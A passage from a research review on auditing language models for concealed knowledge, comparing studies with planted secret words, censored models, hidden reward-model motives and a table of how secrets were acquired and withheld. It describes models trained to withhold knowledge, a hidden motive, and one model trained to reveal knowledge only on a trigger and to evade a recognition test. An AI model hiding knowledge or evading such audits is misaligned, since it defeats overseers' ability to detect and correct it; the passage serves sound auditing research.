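The comparison was still uneven, because the NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit and so already had knowledge of the fictitious study in its weights. When a description mentions the study, that information may have come from the activation, or the activation may have encoded only an odd recipe and the verbalizer supplied the rest from its weights. The same ambiguity arose when Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer, but not its target, on facts about invented people.

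This may matter less to an auditor than it did in that experiment. If a copy of the suspect model mentions the study, the model's weights must contain information about the study, wherever in the process that information emerged. But the mention does not show that the study influenced the recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could test this by starting the verbalizer from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5, which never saw the documents.

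Other choices could also affect the success rates. The researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Every audited model had a hidden motive, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the same auditors would report one in a model that had none.

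### Do planted secrets resemble ordinary knowledge?

The models built for these studies differ from a model that withholds knowledge without researchers having set it up to do so, and the differences can make a secret either easier or harder to find. A model's knowledge and its concealment can also have separate origins, and in most of these studies researchers planted at least one of the two.

| Experiment | How the model acquired the knowledge | Why it withheld it |
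|---|---|---|
| Secret word, user's gender | Researchers' fine-tuning | Researchers' fine-tuning |
| Encoded instruction | The prompt | Researchers' fine-tuning |
| Recognition test | Ordinary training | Instructions or researchers' training |
| Censored models | Ordinary training | Developers' training |
| Reward-model biases | Invented documents | Researchers' training |

A model that has learned one secret from a narrow set of conversations may represent it almost all the time, whereas there is no reason for knowledge of who wrote *Lolly Willowes* to appear in the activations until someone mentions the book. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an earlier draft of their study because they trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made internal methods unrealistically effective on the secret word.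 The revised training included ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related chat.

Other features of planted secrets make them harder to find. The training for the secret word strongly suppressed one English word, which blocks methods that depend on the model producing it. Ordinary training seldom singles out a word in this way. But Cywiński and colleagues suspect that secrets that develop over several stages of training would be spread more widely through a model, and so be harder to extract than the ones they planted.

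The censored models come closest to an ordinary case, but the facts they withhold are ones that other models give freely. Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, because an occasional truthful answer is evidence that the knowledge exists. That choice leaves out facts that a model has stored but never reveals.

Training could also teach a model to avoid detection. Dingeto trained a model to reveal its knowledge only when a trigger was present, and to make the right option indistinguishable from the wrong ones on the recognition test. Recognition fell to the level seen on questions the model could not answer, yet its accuracy was still 0.71 with the trigger. None of the other studies trained a model to evade methods that read its internals.
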